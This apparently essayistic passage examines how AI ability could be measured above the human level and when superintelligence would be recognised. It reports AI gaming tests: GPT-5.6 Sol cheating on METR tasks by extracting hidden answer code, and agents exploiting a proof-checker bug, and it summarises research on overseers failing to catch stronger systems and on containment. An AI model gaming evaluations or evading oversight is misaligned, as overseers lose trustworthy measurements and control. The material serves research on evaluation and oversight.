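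Even when two forecasters use the same definitions, a disagreement about when the interval starts may come with a disagreement about its length. In the AI Futures Project's simulations, early automation of coding tends to go with a fast takeoff, because some of the same assumptions speed up progress both before and after automation. Kokotajlo isn't sure this is right, because if automation comes late, companies will have far more computing power by then, and takeoff could be extremely fast.

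The most extreme disagreement appears in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, for which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics for eight weeks in 2023. Both groups expected AI to exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, with median probabilities of 88% and 90%. But the worried group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

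That endpoint concerns power rather than ability, so the 405 years aren't a direct estimate of disagreement about takeoff. Some sceptics thought physical abilities would matter, or that a long tail of tasks would still require people. But the groups also disagreed about how long AI would take to get far beyond humans in all relevant domains. Rosenberg and colleagues say more research is needed on why the sceptics expect such a long gap between powerful AI and displacement, and on when they expect superintelligence.

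A cleaner test would ask the same people for the time to several endpoints from one start. Even then, the effects of endpoints and beliefs wouldn't simply add up, because a small disagreement about progress matters more when the endpoint is higher. In the model at the beginning of this section, a forecaster who expects $r = 0.7$ and one who expects $r = 1.2$ agree exactly on how long the first order of magnitude takes. They differ by 7 years at six orders of magnitude, 36 at twelve, and 323 at twenty-three.

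## Which measurements still work above the human level?

Forecasters could settle some of these disagreements by watching how fast AI improves, but only with measurements that keep working once AI is better than people. Most tests need people to do the same task, supply the right answer or judge the result. The Legg–Hutter score needs none of these, but nobody can compute it exactly. How far above the human level a practical test works depends mostly on what it needs people to do.

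### Tests that people have to take too

METR's time horizon is probably the most widely cited measure of AI progress, and it depends on people more than most. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the METR paper that introduced it, defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve, which has the form

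$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/T)^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is the time a person needs, $P(t)$ is the model's chance of success, and $T$ is the time horizon. The exponent $\beta$ sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. With $T = 2$ hours and $\beta = 1$, the model succeeds at 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

To locate $T$, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and others that it can't. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that when Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, METR's estimate was about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it," wrote METR's David Rein.

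The suite has very few long tasks. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less. METR's enlarged suite, introduced in January 2026, has 228 tasks, but only five take 16 hours or longer. If all five took exactly 16 hours, a model with a true success rate of 50% would solve at least four of them about 19% of the time, and a model with a true rate of 90% would do so 92% of the time. With $\beta = 1$, the first model has a horizon of 16 hours and the second has one of 144. Five tasks can't reliably tell them apart, and rerunning those tasks doesn't enlarge the sample. In May 2026, METR added a notice to its chart, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

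METR could write longer tasks, but people would have to do them to establish how long they take. At $100 an hour, having three people attempt a 16-hour task costs $4,800. Having them attempt a task that takes a working year of 2,000 hours costs $600,000, and the results take a year to arrive. If horizons double every four months, they grow eightfold in that time. METR already lacks reliable human times for some tasks, and uses experts' estimates or the times of staff who were checking that the task worked.

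Errors in the human times affect the horizon more than its growth rate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that an error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3. Counting the attempts at which people failed would raise horizons by 28 to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that multiplies all horizons by the same factor doesn't change their growth rate. This reasoning doesn't hold if the error differs between short and long tasks. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project suspects that METR used more skilled people for the longer tasks, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data from METR.

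The choice of tasks matters as well. When METR (2026) enlarged its suite in January, the estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, though the models hadn't changed. Equal ratios of human time also may not be equal steps in difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 AIs without assuming equal steps, and found that tasks that take humans 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

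### Three horizons for one model

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got three incompatible estimates, depending on how it treated attempts in which the model cheated. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task rules out. The model did this often, and in one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

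| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five working years. METR considers none of the three a robust measurement. It relied instead on benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to conclude that the model was not far beyond its rivals. That was sensible, but relying on the trend does not help detect a break in it.

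Kokotajlo had raised this worry in December 2025. Because tasks and human timings get exponentially more expensive as horizons grow, he feared that METR would have "basically given up" on measuring horizons by 2027. It might then be impossible to tell steady growth from a sudden rise. Suppose two models each have a 16-hour horizon, and the first doubling among their successors takes four months. If every later doubling also takes four months, the horizon is 128 hours after a year. If each doubling instead takes 0.7 times as long as the last, the horizon passes 1,000 hours within the year and grows without limit in the month or two after that. A test suite that is reliable only up to 16 hours would give the same result in both cases, "more than 16 hours".

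METR is still trying to measure advanced models, and in November 2026 it published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, METR added more open-ended tasks and others that it estimates would take people far longer than the old ones. It also tested judgement by asking models to design new AI evaluations, but its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

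These additions raise the ceiling and also change what METR needs from people. Estimating how long a task would take people is less work than timing them, but the estimate is harder to check when nobody has done the task. Staff can tell that an evaluation design is useless only while they understand evaluation design better than the model does. If a later model proposed a design too good for them to recognise, they might mark it as useless too.

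A long horizon on METR's tasks is also weak evidence of how well AI does other work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete real research tasks at the company on their own. Between March and October 2026, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. That suggests a 50% horizon of two or three hours, compared with the 12 hours METR reports for a model released in February. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, concludes from data like these that the METR chart badly misleads people about what AI can do. This criticism is fair to forecasters who read the chart as a measure of general ability, but less fair to METR, which warns that its tasks are much cleaner than most paid work and expects horizons across valuable tasks to differ by several orders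 of magnitude. Even within OpenAI, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

### What is an infinite time horizon?

More tasks and more money wouldn't remove the deepest limit, which is in the definition. A toy model from a discussion on the AI Futures Project's blog makes it visible. An AI starts a task ahead of a person, because it knows more and types faster, but the person makes better use of extra time and eventually catches up. If both improve at a constant rate, the person catches up after

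$$T = \frac{a_0 - p_0}{p - a}$$

where $a_0$ and $p_0$ are the starting levels of the AI and the person, and $a$ and $p$ are their rates. Suppose the AI starts 10 points ahead and the person gains 2 points an hour. An AI that gains 1 point an hour has a horizon of 10 hours. At 1.9 points an hour, the horizon is 100 hours. At 2 it is infinite, since the person never catches up, and it is still infinite at 20. The measure can't tell an AI that just equals people in its use of time from one that is ten times as good.

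The reader who set out the model doesn't accept that horizons become infinite, because any real system is finite. He expects them to keep growing past 100 years and then past 1,000. But he estimates that one engineer does at most ten years of actual software engineering in a career, so nobody could do a 200-year task alone. Only a team could supply the human time, and the test would then compare the AI with a group of people. Whether or not horizons become infinite, timing individuals can show that an AI has caught up with them on this kind of task, but not how far it has surpassed them.

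### Letting machines play each other

The same reader remarks that he can't tell a chess engine rated 3300 from one rated 3700. He doesn't need to, because the engines can play each other. Chess ratings use a system devised by the physicist Arpad Elo, in which the difference between two ratings predicts the result:

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

$R_A$ and $R_B$ are the players' ratings. $E_A$ is player A's expected score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½. The reader's two engines are 400 rating points apart, so the formula gives the stronger one an expected score of 10/11, or about 0.91. Over 100 games, it should score about 91 points. After each game, a player's rating goes up if the score was better than expected and down if it was worse.

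The rules of chess determine who wins, so people can rank engines by their results without understanding the moves. This still works when engines beat every grandmaster, and a new engine extends the scale by beating the old ones. The rankings measure real differences above the human level, and they depend far less on people than METR's timings do.

Elo ratings have no natural zero. Adding 1,000 points to every player's rating would leave every predicted result the same, so you can't tell from a rating of 3700 how close an engine is to perfect play. Ratings also depend on who plays whom. Magnus Carlsen's record rating of 2882 comes from games against people, while engines get their ratings mostly from games against other engines, so the two can't reliably be compared. Near perfect play, rating differences also shrink because most games end in draws. Organisers of engine tournaments already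 start games from unbalanced positions to get more wins.

Computers have tabulated the result of perfect play for every chess position with seven or fewer pieces, including the kings. A program can use this table to grade an engine's moves exactly in this small part of chess, without an opponent. Almost no interesting task outside games has such a table.

### The Go programs that lost to a trick

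An Elo rating predicts results against opponents like the ones a player has already met, but it can miss large weaknesses against other opponents. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any professional. Their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

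Their program didn't play Go well. It let KataGo surround a small group of its stones, then surrounded KataGo's ring from the outside. KataGo didn't detect the danger until it was too late to save the ring. People could also learn the trick. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of Wang's co-authors, used it to win 14 of 15 games without a computer's help.

Developers then tried to repair the weakness. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng et al., 2024) tested three defences: training KataGo on examples of the trick, alternating many rounds of attack and defence, and building a new program with a different kind of neural network. The defences helped against attacks the programs had already seen, but newly trained attackers won 91%, 81% and 78% of their games against the respective defences, mostly with variations on the same trick.

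KataGo's rating was accurate in that it beat everyone who played ordinary Go. Whether that makes it superhuman depends on the definition. KataGo outperforms the best players on average, but Genewein and colleagues require an ASI to outperform people reliably, and KataGo doesn't, because a prepared amateur can beat it. Establishing reliability requires searching for weaknesses, and finding none is weak evidence if the searchers are less capable than the system.

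Even a flawless Go rating would measure skill at only one game. To compare models more generally, Genewein and colleagues recommend benchmark stitching, which puts many tests and models on one scale by using the models that different tests have in common. Like Elo, it doesn't need a human score. But someone must be able to mark each test, and the scale can't measure further improvement once the best model gets everything right. It also covers only the abilities that its tests measure.

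### Answers that are easier to check than to find

People can test a system that is better than they are by giving it problems whose answers are easier to check than to find. For example, finding the two prime factors of 8,051 takes some trial and error, but anyone can check in a few seconds that 83 × 97 = 8,051. Many harder problems have the same property.

AI has already produced results of this kind. Genewein and colleagues give faster algorithms for multiplying matrices (tables of numbers) as one example. In 2025, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The best general method until then, from 1969, needed 49. Anyone can confirm that the new method gives the right answer by expanding the algebra, without knowing how AlphaEvolve found it.

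Mathematical proofs are easier to check than to find, but checking a long one can still occupy experts for months. Lean, a programming language for mathematics, automates most of the checking. Someone writes the proof in Lean, and a small program checks that every step follows from the rules. People still have to trust that program and make sure that the theorem stated in Lean is the one they meant to prove.

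The second condition can fail. In late 2025, Aristotle, a system built by the company Harmonic, proved an easier version of a problem left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and Lean accepted the proof. Mathematicians then noticed that this version was based on one of Erdős's own statements of the problem, while the harder version from an earlier paper was still open. The proof was correct, but the headline "AI solves Erdős problem" needed a qualification, which checking the proof in Lean couldn't reveal.

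Erdős left more than a thousand problems, and in 2026 the research institute Epoch AI compiled a set of those still open. Open problems make an unusual test because nobody knows the answers. Humanity's combined score starts at zero, so one correct proof achieves something that all of humanity had not. Such a proof doesn't show that an AI has reached the civilization endpoint, because that endpoint concerns what people could do, not just what they have done. Some Erdős problems have defeated famous mathematicians for decades, but others have had perhaps a few hours' attention, and an AI that solves one of those may only be the first to have tried seriously.

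It can also be hard to know whether a problem is open. In October 2025, OpenAI staff announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. GPT-5 had found the solutions in published papers. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the main website on the problems, explained that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution.

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many came with proofs in Lean, and OpenAI warned that the results without them could contain errors. A computer can check a Lean proof in minutes or hours, so people have to read only the definitions and the theorem, but a manuscript without one needs a referee. If 300 manuscripts lacked Lean proofs and each took an expert 40 hours to check, the checking would take 12,000 hours, or six years of full-time work for one expert, and the model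 could presumably write the next batch much sooner.

Even a complete set of correct proofs would show superiority only at proving theorems, and perhaps only the kind of theorems the model chose to attempt. Mathematicians also judge which questions are worth asking and which definitions are fruitful, and Lean cannot grade those judgments.

### Waiting for the world to answer

Predictions need no human judge, because they can be checked against what happens. A common measure is the Brier score, where lower is better. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecaster who gave 80% to an event that happened scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, and one who gave 60% scores 0.16. If an AI keeps scoring lower than the best human forecasters on the same questions, it is better than they are at forecasting such events,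 even if nobody can follow its reasoning.

Measuring forecasting skill above the human level can require many questions. Suppose an AI's score is better than a person's by 0.01 on average, and the difference varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 0.1. We would need about 400 independent questions to make the average difference twice as large as its standard error. We could score questions about next week quickly, but we would have to wait twenty years to score questions about the next twenty years. Scores also have a ceiling, since no forecaster can do better on a fair coin toss than a 50% forecast.

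Scientists can sometimes test predictions against answers that already exist. In the CASP contests, organisers give competitors the chemical sequences of proteins whose shapes laboratories have worked out but not yet published. In 2020, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 reached a median accuracy score of 92.4 out of 100, far ahead of every other entrant. The judges could score the predictions without making their own because they had the measured shapes.

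Working devices provide similar evidence. Passengers can tell that an aeroplane flies without understanding aerodynamics, and a trial can show that a drug works before anyone knows why. But a test only shows how something performs under the test's conditions. A bridge that carries every test load this year may still corrode within ten years, and a system that has information about the test can aim at passing it, as GPT-5.6 Sol did with METR's hidden test code. Each successful device is also evidence of ability only in its own field. Successful devices from a thousand fields would be evidence of more general ability, but people would have to build and test them all.

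### Catching contradictions

Many questions have no proof to check and no future event that will settle them. For these, *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposes looking for contradictions among a model's answers. People can know that two answers can't both be right even if they don't know which one is.

Fluri and colleagues tested the chess engine Leela. If a position has no pawns and neither side can castle, its mirror image is equivalent, so Leela should give both the same chance of winning. It usually did, but the researchers also found equivalent pairs that it judged very differently. GPT-4 predicted that sports records would get better, then worse, then better again, although a record can't get worse. An AI judge granted a defendant bail only after the researchers added a felony to his criminal record.

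These consistency checks work at any level of ability, but they are mainly useful for finding errors. A contradiction proves that at least one answer is wrong. Consistency proves very little, because a forecaster that answers "50%" to every yes-or-no question never contradicts itself about whether an event will or won't happen, yet its forecasts are useless. A contradiction also doesn't show that a system is below the human level, since Leela contradicts itself and still plays chess far better than any person.

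A later paper, *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024), found that consistency can be more informative when all the systems are trying to forecast well. It measured an AI's inconsistency by how much money a trader could make by exploiting it. If an AI gives each of two rival candidates a 60% chance of winning, a trader can sell it a bet on each for 60 cents that pays $1 if that candidate wins. The trader collects $1.20 and pays out at most $1, making at least 20 cents whoever wins. More consistent AI forecasters also tended to have better Brier scores once the outcomes were known. This correlation is useful because consistency can be measured before then. But it was found among language models of 2024, and developers could easily break it by training a model to be consistent.

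### Can a weaker judge follow an argument between stronger debaters?

In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei suggest having two AIs argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge. They hope that a lie is harder to defend than to expose. Suppose an argument rests on two claims, each of those on two more, and so on for 20 levels. The bottom level has about a million claims, far more than anyone could read. But if one debater points to the weaker claim at each level, the judge needs to follow only one path of 20 steps to find where the argument fails.

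Experiments give this some support. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) tested debate with questions about stories that the debaters could read and the judges couldn't. Human judges chose the right one of two answers 60% of the time without a debate and 88% of the time with one. For AI judges, the figures were 48% and 76%. However, the judges lacked information rather than ability. They could have answered the questions themselves if they had read the story, and the debaters could quote from it. A person judging a superhuman physicist might have every relevant document and still not understand the argument.

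In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested weaker AI judges on a wider range of tasks. Debate again helped when the judge hadn't seen the text. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, the results were mixed, and sometimes the judge did as well answering alone.

Debate also has a theoretical weakness. A dishonest debater can present a long argument containing an error that neither side can find, so the honest debater can't tell which part to challenge. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) describes rules under which an honest debater can still win without using much more computation than its opponent. The proof assumes that the argument is stable, which means, roughly, that small errors in judging its parts don't change the conclusion. How many real arguments meet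 this condition is an empirical question.

### How quickly oversight gets harder

In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how the chance of successful oversight changes with the gap in ability between a weaker overseer and a stronger system. They treated oversight as a game in which the system tries to get past the overseer, and gave both sides Elo ratings. They ran four such games between language models. In Mafia, a party game, players try to find the liar among them. In Backdoor Code, the overseer looks for a hidden flaw in a program. The other two were a debate and a war game.

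They found that skill at each game rises with general ability only over a certain range. Below that range, models are too weak to play properly, and above it, further ability stops helping. They used these curves to calculate how well oversight would work in a chain where a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Smaller steps are easier to oversee, but the chain then needs more of them, and each is another chance to fail. If each of four steps succeeds 90% of the time, the whole chain succeeds only 66% of the time.

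With the best number of steps, and a final system 400 points above the first overseer in general ability, the estimated success rates were:

| Game | Chance that oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| War game | 9.4% |

The rates fall further as the gap widens. They are extrapolated from games between models that people could still evaluate. The games differ so much that a single "success rate of oversight" would mean little. The rates also measure whether an overseer can catch a system working against it, which is harder than grading one that is trying to help.

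The scale for general ability still depends on people. Engels and colleagues took it from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. If visitors could no longer tell which answer was better, they would vote more or less at random, and the two models would get about the same rating even if one were much more capable.

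## Could anyone tell that superintelligence had arrived?

When people can't tell which of two answers is better, developers lose a way to rank their models and part of what they use to improve them, because training and research both depend on trying things and keeping those that give better results. Genewein and colleagues describe an evaluation problem, which is the difficulty of telling whether general ability has improved once it is above the human level. They list it among the possible bottlenecks between human-level AI and ASI, and warn that without good feedback, improvement "may stall or degenerate".

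A small model shows how either could happen. Suppose a developer tries many changes to a system. Half of them would raise its ability by one point and half would lower it by one point. The developer keeps a change if the system then scores higher on a test, and the test ranks the two versions correctly with probability $q$. The average gain per change tried is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}q - \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - q) = q - \tfrac{1}{2}$$

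With $q = 0.9$, a hundred changes add 40 points on average. With $q = 0.6$ they add 10, and with $q = 0.5$ they add nothing. Below 0.5, the system gets worse while its scores go up. That could happen if human graders preferred confident answers and could no longer tell that those answers were more often wrong.

More capable AI is also better at finding a test's flaws, which makes the test less reliable. Genewein and colleagues describe a pattern in recent incidents where developers gave a group of AI agents a goal, an automated evaluator and a lot of computing power. When ordinary approaches failed, the agents tried others, including some that the evaluator's designers hadn't anticipated and the evaluator couldn't detect. In a case study by Paglieri and colleagues (2026), agents at a simulated conference tried to prove harder and harder conjectures. One agent found a bug in the proof checker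 that let it swap a hard problem for a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but they had no power to stop the cheating.

Genewein and colleagues suggest two ways to get feedback above the human level. Developers could automate the production of tests, for example by having one AI set problems for another, or they could give AI an open-ended goal such as scientific progress. Automation can produce plenty of tests, but nobody knows how to make a practical set that measures general ability. Scientific progress requires general ability, but discoveries are too rare for developers to work out which of the many changes they made in a week helped.

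The evaluation problem affects when superintelligence arrives as well as whether anyone notices. If developers can improve only what they can measure, AI may improve quickly in programming and mathematics, where computers can check much of the work, and stall in fields where nobody can check it. It would then take a long time to surpass the best human at "virtually all" tasks. Superintelligence would also be less likely to arrive unnoticed, because its developers would have had to recognise the improvements that led to it. It could still go unnoticed, though, if skills that AI learns on checkable problems carry over to others without anyone measuring them.

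### What computability theory rules out

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues make a broader argument in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016, published in a journal in 2021). They mainly argue that no procedure can guarantee the containment of a superintelligent machine. They add that "we may not even know when superintelligent machines have arrived", because no general procedure can decide whether a program is superintelligent.

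This argument relies on Rice's theorem, which concerns what a program does rather than how it is written. It is easy to check whether a program has fewer than 1,000 lines. But if some programs have a behavioural property and others don't, no procedure can correctly determine for every program whether it has that property.

To see why, suppose a procedure could always identify superintelligence. Given a superintelligent program, $S$, and any other program, $P$, we could write a third program, $Q$, that first runs $P$ and, if $P$ ever finishes, behaves exactly like $S$. If $P$ finishes, $Q$ is superintelligent. If $P$ runs forever, $Q$ never reaches $S$ and does nothing useful. Applying the procedure to $Q$ would therefore reveal whether $P$ ever finishes. As we saw with AIXI, no procedure can determine this for every program, so the procedure can't exist. Alfonseca and colleagues use the same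 construction, with a program that harms people in place of $S$, to show that no procedure can identify every harmful program.

The proof is sound, but it only rules out a procedure that works for every possible program, including programs like $Q$ that someone has built to defeat it. People will have to judge one system, or a few, which they can run and observe. Rice's theorem also applies to "plays chess well", at least if there is no time limit, but people can still find out that a particular engine beats grandmasters.

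An example in Alfonseca and colleagues' paper illustrates the difference. A busy beaver is a program that writes the most symbols before stopping of any program its size. No general procedure can identify busy beavers, but mathematicians had identified them for the smallest sizes. For the next size up, the paper reports a leading candidate that stops after 47,176,870 steps, and about 40 other programs that nobody had yet proved would run forever. In 2024, an online collaboration proved that all of these programs run forever.

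Deadlines also help, because we can find out whether a system solves a problem within a year by running it for a year and checking the answer. Computability theory is therefore no obstacle to testing a system on a finite list of tasks with time limits, provided that someone can mark the answers. It is still an obstacle to calculating an average over all computable tasks, such as the Legg–Hutter score, because there are infinitely many of them.

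In practice, we can test a system statistically. Suppose it completes all of 300 tasks chosen at random from a long list. A system that failed at 1% of the tasks on the list would have less than a 5% chance of doing this, since $0.99^{300} \approx 0.049$. We can therefore be fairly confident that the true failure rate is below 1%, even without knowing how the system works. Examiners reason similarly when they license doctors and pilots after testing them on a small part of the work they will do.

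The inference holds only if the list contains the right tasks and someone can grade the answers. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) warns that people won't always be able to verify solutions. A system may also score below its ability because the test conditions don't suit it or because it misleads its evaluators. These are good reasons to doubt that a test would reveal superintelligence, and Rice's theorem adds little to them.

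### Passing the best human

The best-human endpoint is the easiest of the three to test, because the comparison is with people who exist. For each task, the AI and the best human can do the same work under the same conditions, and judges can compare the results without knowing which is which.

Even when machines have clearly surpassed humans, the date they did so may be uncertain. Computers are usually said to have passed the best human chess player in May 1997, when Deep Blue beat Kasparov. But that match lasted only six games, and Deep Blue won by a single point. Computers and world champions were still drawing matches in 2002 and 2003, so computers may not have been reliably better until several years after 1997.

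More games would have given a better answer. If an AI wins 60% of its contests against a champion, its lead over an even score reaches two standard errors after about 100 contests. Testing 1,000 tasks this way would take 100,000 contests, many of them against people with little time to spare. This would be manageable for tasks that take an hour, but impractical for tasks such as building up a research laboratory, which a champion may do only once or twice in a career.

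Holding the contests early would also be wise. Once experts have worked with AI for years, some will have learned new ideas from it, and others will have stopped practising skills they no longer need. Their performance would then no longer show how good the best human was before AI.

Contests can't settle which tasks count toward superintelligence. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI, Claude, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous unsolved problems in mathematics. Two days later, Elon Musk declared on X that superintelligence had undeniably arrived. His post named no model and offered no specific evidence, according to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026). The AI researcher Yann LeCun replied to Musk that no car could yet drive itself in all conditions, although most 17-year-olds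 learn to drive in about 20 hours.

Musk and LeCun could agree about every test result and still disagree about whether superintelligence had arrived if they defined it differently. Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence* quotes a definition from Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, as AI that "surpasses human intelligence in every way". LeCun's objection is decisive if "every way" includes driving, but much weaker if the definition covers only desk work.

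### Passing civilization

To tell whether AI has passed humanity as a whole, we would have to know what humanity would have achieved without it. Nobody can make that comparison, because there is only one humanity and it is already using AI.

Genewein and colleagues' smaller comparison group, tens of thousands of experts with 2010 technology, is not much more practical. A single problem would take ten years and cost $60 billion, assuming 30,000 experts at $200,000 a year each. The experts would also have to forget everything they had learned since 2010. Genewein and colleagues describe the group as hypothetical, so they presumably don't expect anyone to assemble it.

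We could instead estimate what people would have done without AI from what they did before. Suppose that deaths from a disease fall by 30 percentage points in the ten years after researchers start using advanced AI. If people alone would have achieved a fall of 10 points, AI added 20, twice as much as they would have managed, but if they would have achieved 20, AI added 10, only half as much. Both estimates might fit the earlier record equally well. Even if we knew which was right, we would learn only what AI adds to human work, not what it could do without people.

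An experiment could improve the estimate. We could give AI to 100 laboratories, chosen at random, and withhold it from another 100. But the laboratories without AI would read the others' papers and so benefit from AI anyway. Hiding the papers would solve that problem, but we would still learn only about laboratories, and not about governments, markets or schools.

Developers could also compare an AI with a research field's past work. They could train the AI only on material from before 2010, give it a problem that the field worked on between 2010 and 2020, and compare its solution with what the field achieved. This test needs no second humanity because the human side of the experiment is already complete. But matching a real research field is easier than matching an ideal group of the same size. Developers would also have to keep all later knowledge out of the training material, including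 anything they themselves knew about the answer when they chose the problem.

These difficulties matter most close to the endpoint. If an AI cured most major diseases within a year, it would hardly matter whether people alone would have needed 50 years or 200. If estimates of what people would have achieved differ by a factor of five, an AI that achieves more than five times the lowest estimate must have passed them all. Bostrom's strong superintelligence, which is "vastly" beyond humanity, would therefore be easier to recognise than a system that had only just passed the civilization baseline, but using it as the endpoint would make the takeoff interval end later.

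### Nearing the limits

Progress should level off near the limits of physics and mathematics, but the bottlenecks that Genewein and colleagues discuss could cause a plateau at almost any level of ability. A test that has become too easy could also make progress appear to level off.

| Possible cause of a plateau | What could restart progress |
|---|---|
| The best systems have reached the top of the test | a harder test, which might show that progress never stopped |
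| Developers have run out of good training data | simulations, or data that AI generates and checks |
| Chips, energy or money are scarce | new factories and power stations, or more efficient AI |
| Research has become harder | more researchers or better ones, human or artificial |
| The current kind of AI can go no further | a different method |
| Governments or companies have slowed development down | a change of policy |
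| AI is near the limits of physics and mathematics | nothing |

We could identify the last cause only by ruling out all the others, which might take decades. A new method might restart progress after any number of failed attempts, as AlphaEvolve did when it beat the 1969 record for multiplying 4 × 4 matrices after 56 years.

A test can stop distinguishing between systems before any of them gets a perfect score. If 50 of the 1,000 answers in the marking key are wrong, a system that gets every question right scores 95%, and a far more capable system would score the same. Someone who didn't know about the errors might conclude that the other 50 questions were too hard for any machine.

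The physical limits are easier to recognise than the mathematical ones because theory gives a value to measure against. An engineer can measure how much energy a chip uses per operation and compare it with Landauer's limit, even if an AI designed the chip and nobody understands the design. Software has no equivalent test, because there is no general method for proving that no better program exists. Genewein and colleagues suggest that for many problems the only way to find out how good an approximate solution can be is to find it and run it. People might therefore be able to confirm that the hardware was near its limit without knowing how much better the software could get.

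### How late recognition lengthens the interval

Suppose that human-level AI arrives on 1 January 2030. On 1 January 2032, a developer finishes a system that has passed the civilization endpoint. The developer spends three months testing it and then publishes the results. Researchers elsewhere need another 18 months to check them and agree that the system is superintelligent. If historians use the date of that agreement, 1 October 2033, they will record a takeoff interval of 45 months, although the true interval was 24 months.

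If effective compute grew tenfold a year, it would grow about 56-fold in those extra 21 months before the experts agreed. The developer would probably have replaced the system long before they reached a verdict on it.

Recognition delay can also exaggerate the difference between endpoints. Suppose that AI passed the best human on 1 January 2031 and passed civilization a year later, and that three months of contests were enough to establish the first of these. The endpoints are 12 months apart, but their recorded dates, 1 April 2031 and 1 October 2033, are 30 months apart. The extra 18 months arise only because the civilization endpoint takes longer to recognise.

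The delay matters most when progress is fast. In the accelerating case worked out earlier, only 16 days separated endpoints 12 and 23 orders of magnitude away. If checking took six months, the recorded time between them would mostly reflect how quickly people did the checking.

If developers kept copies of their old systems, researchers could test them later, which might show which system first passed the endpoint and when it was finished. This would help historians, but not people who needed to react in 2032 and didn't learn about the system until 2033.

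Some rules ignore this correction on purpose. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will any national government publicly declare that Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) has* (2025) asked forecasters whether any government would announce by 31 July 2026 that AGI had been achieved in its country. The date of the announcement was the one that counted, even if the government claimed that the system had been running for years. This is sensible for a question with a deadline, because an announcement is much easier to date than an ability, but the interval between two announcements depends on politics as well as technology.

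### Who would make the announcement?

Developers would usually know first, since they can test a system before anyone else sees it, but they also have the most to gain or lose from the announcement. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) describes a contract tied to a similar milestone, under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. This gave OpenAI a financial reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a financial reason to dispute it.

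Microsoft and OpenAI needed a more exact definition of AGI than the one in OpenAI's charter, which refers to "most economically valuable work". According to press reports, a 2023 agreement said that OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when it had systems that could generate about $100 billion in profit for its early investors. Accountants can measure profit, but a product can generate that much without being very intelligent. Apple made more than $100 billion in profit in its 2025 financial year, mostly by selling phones.

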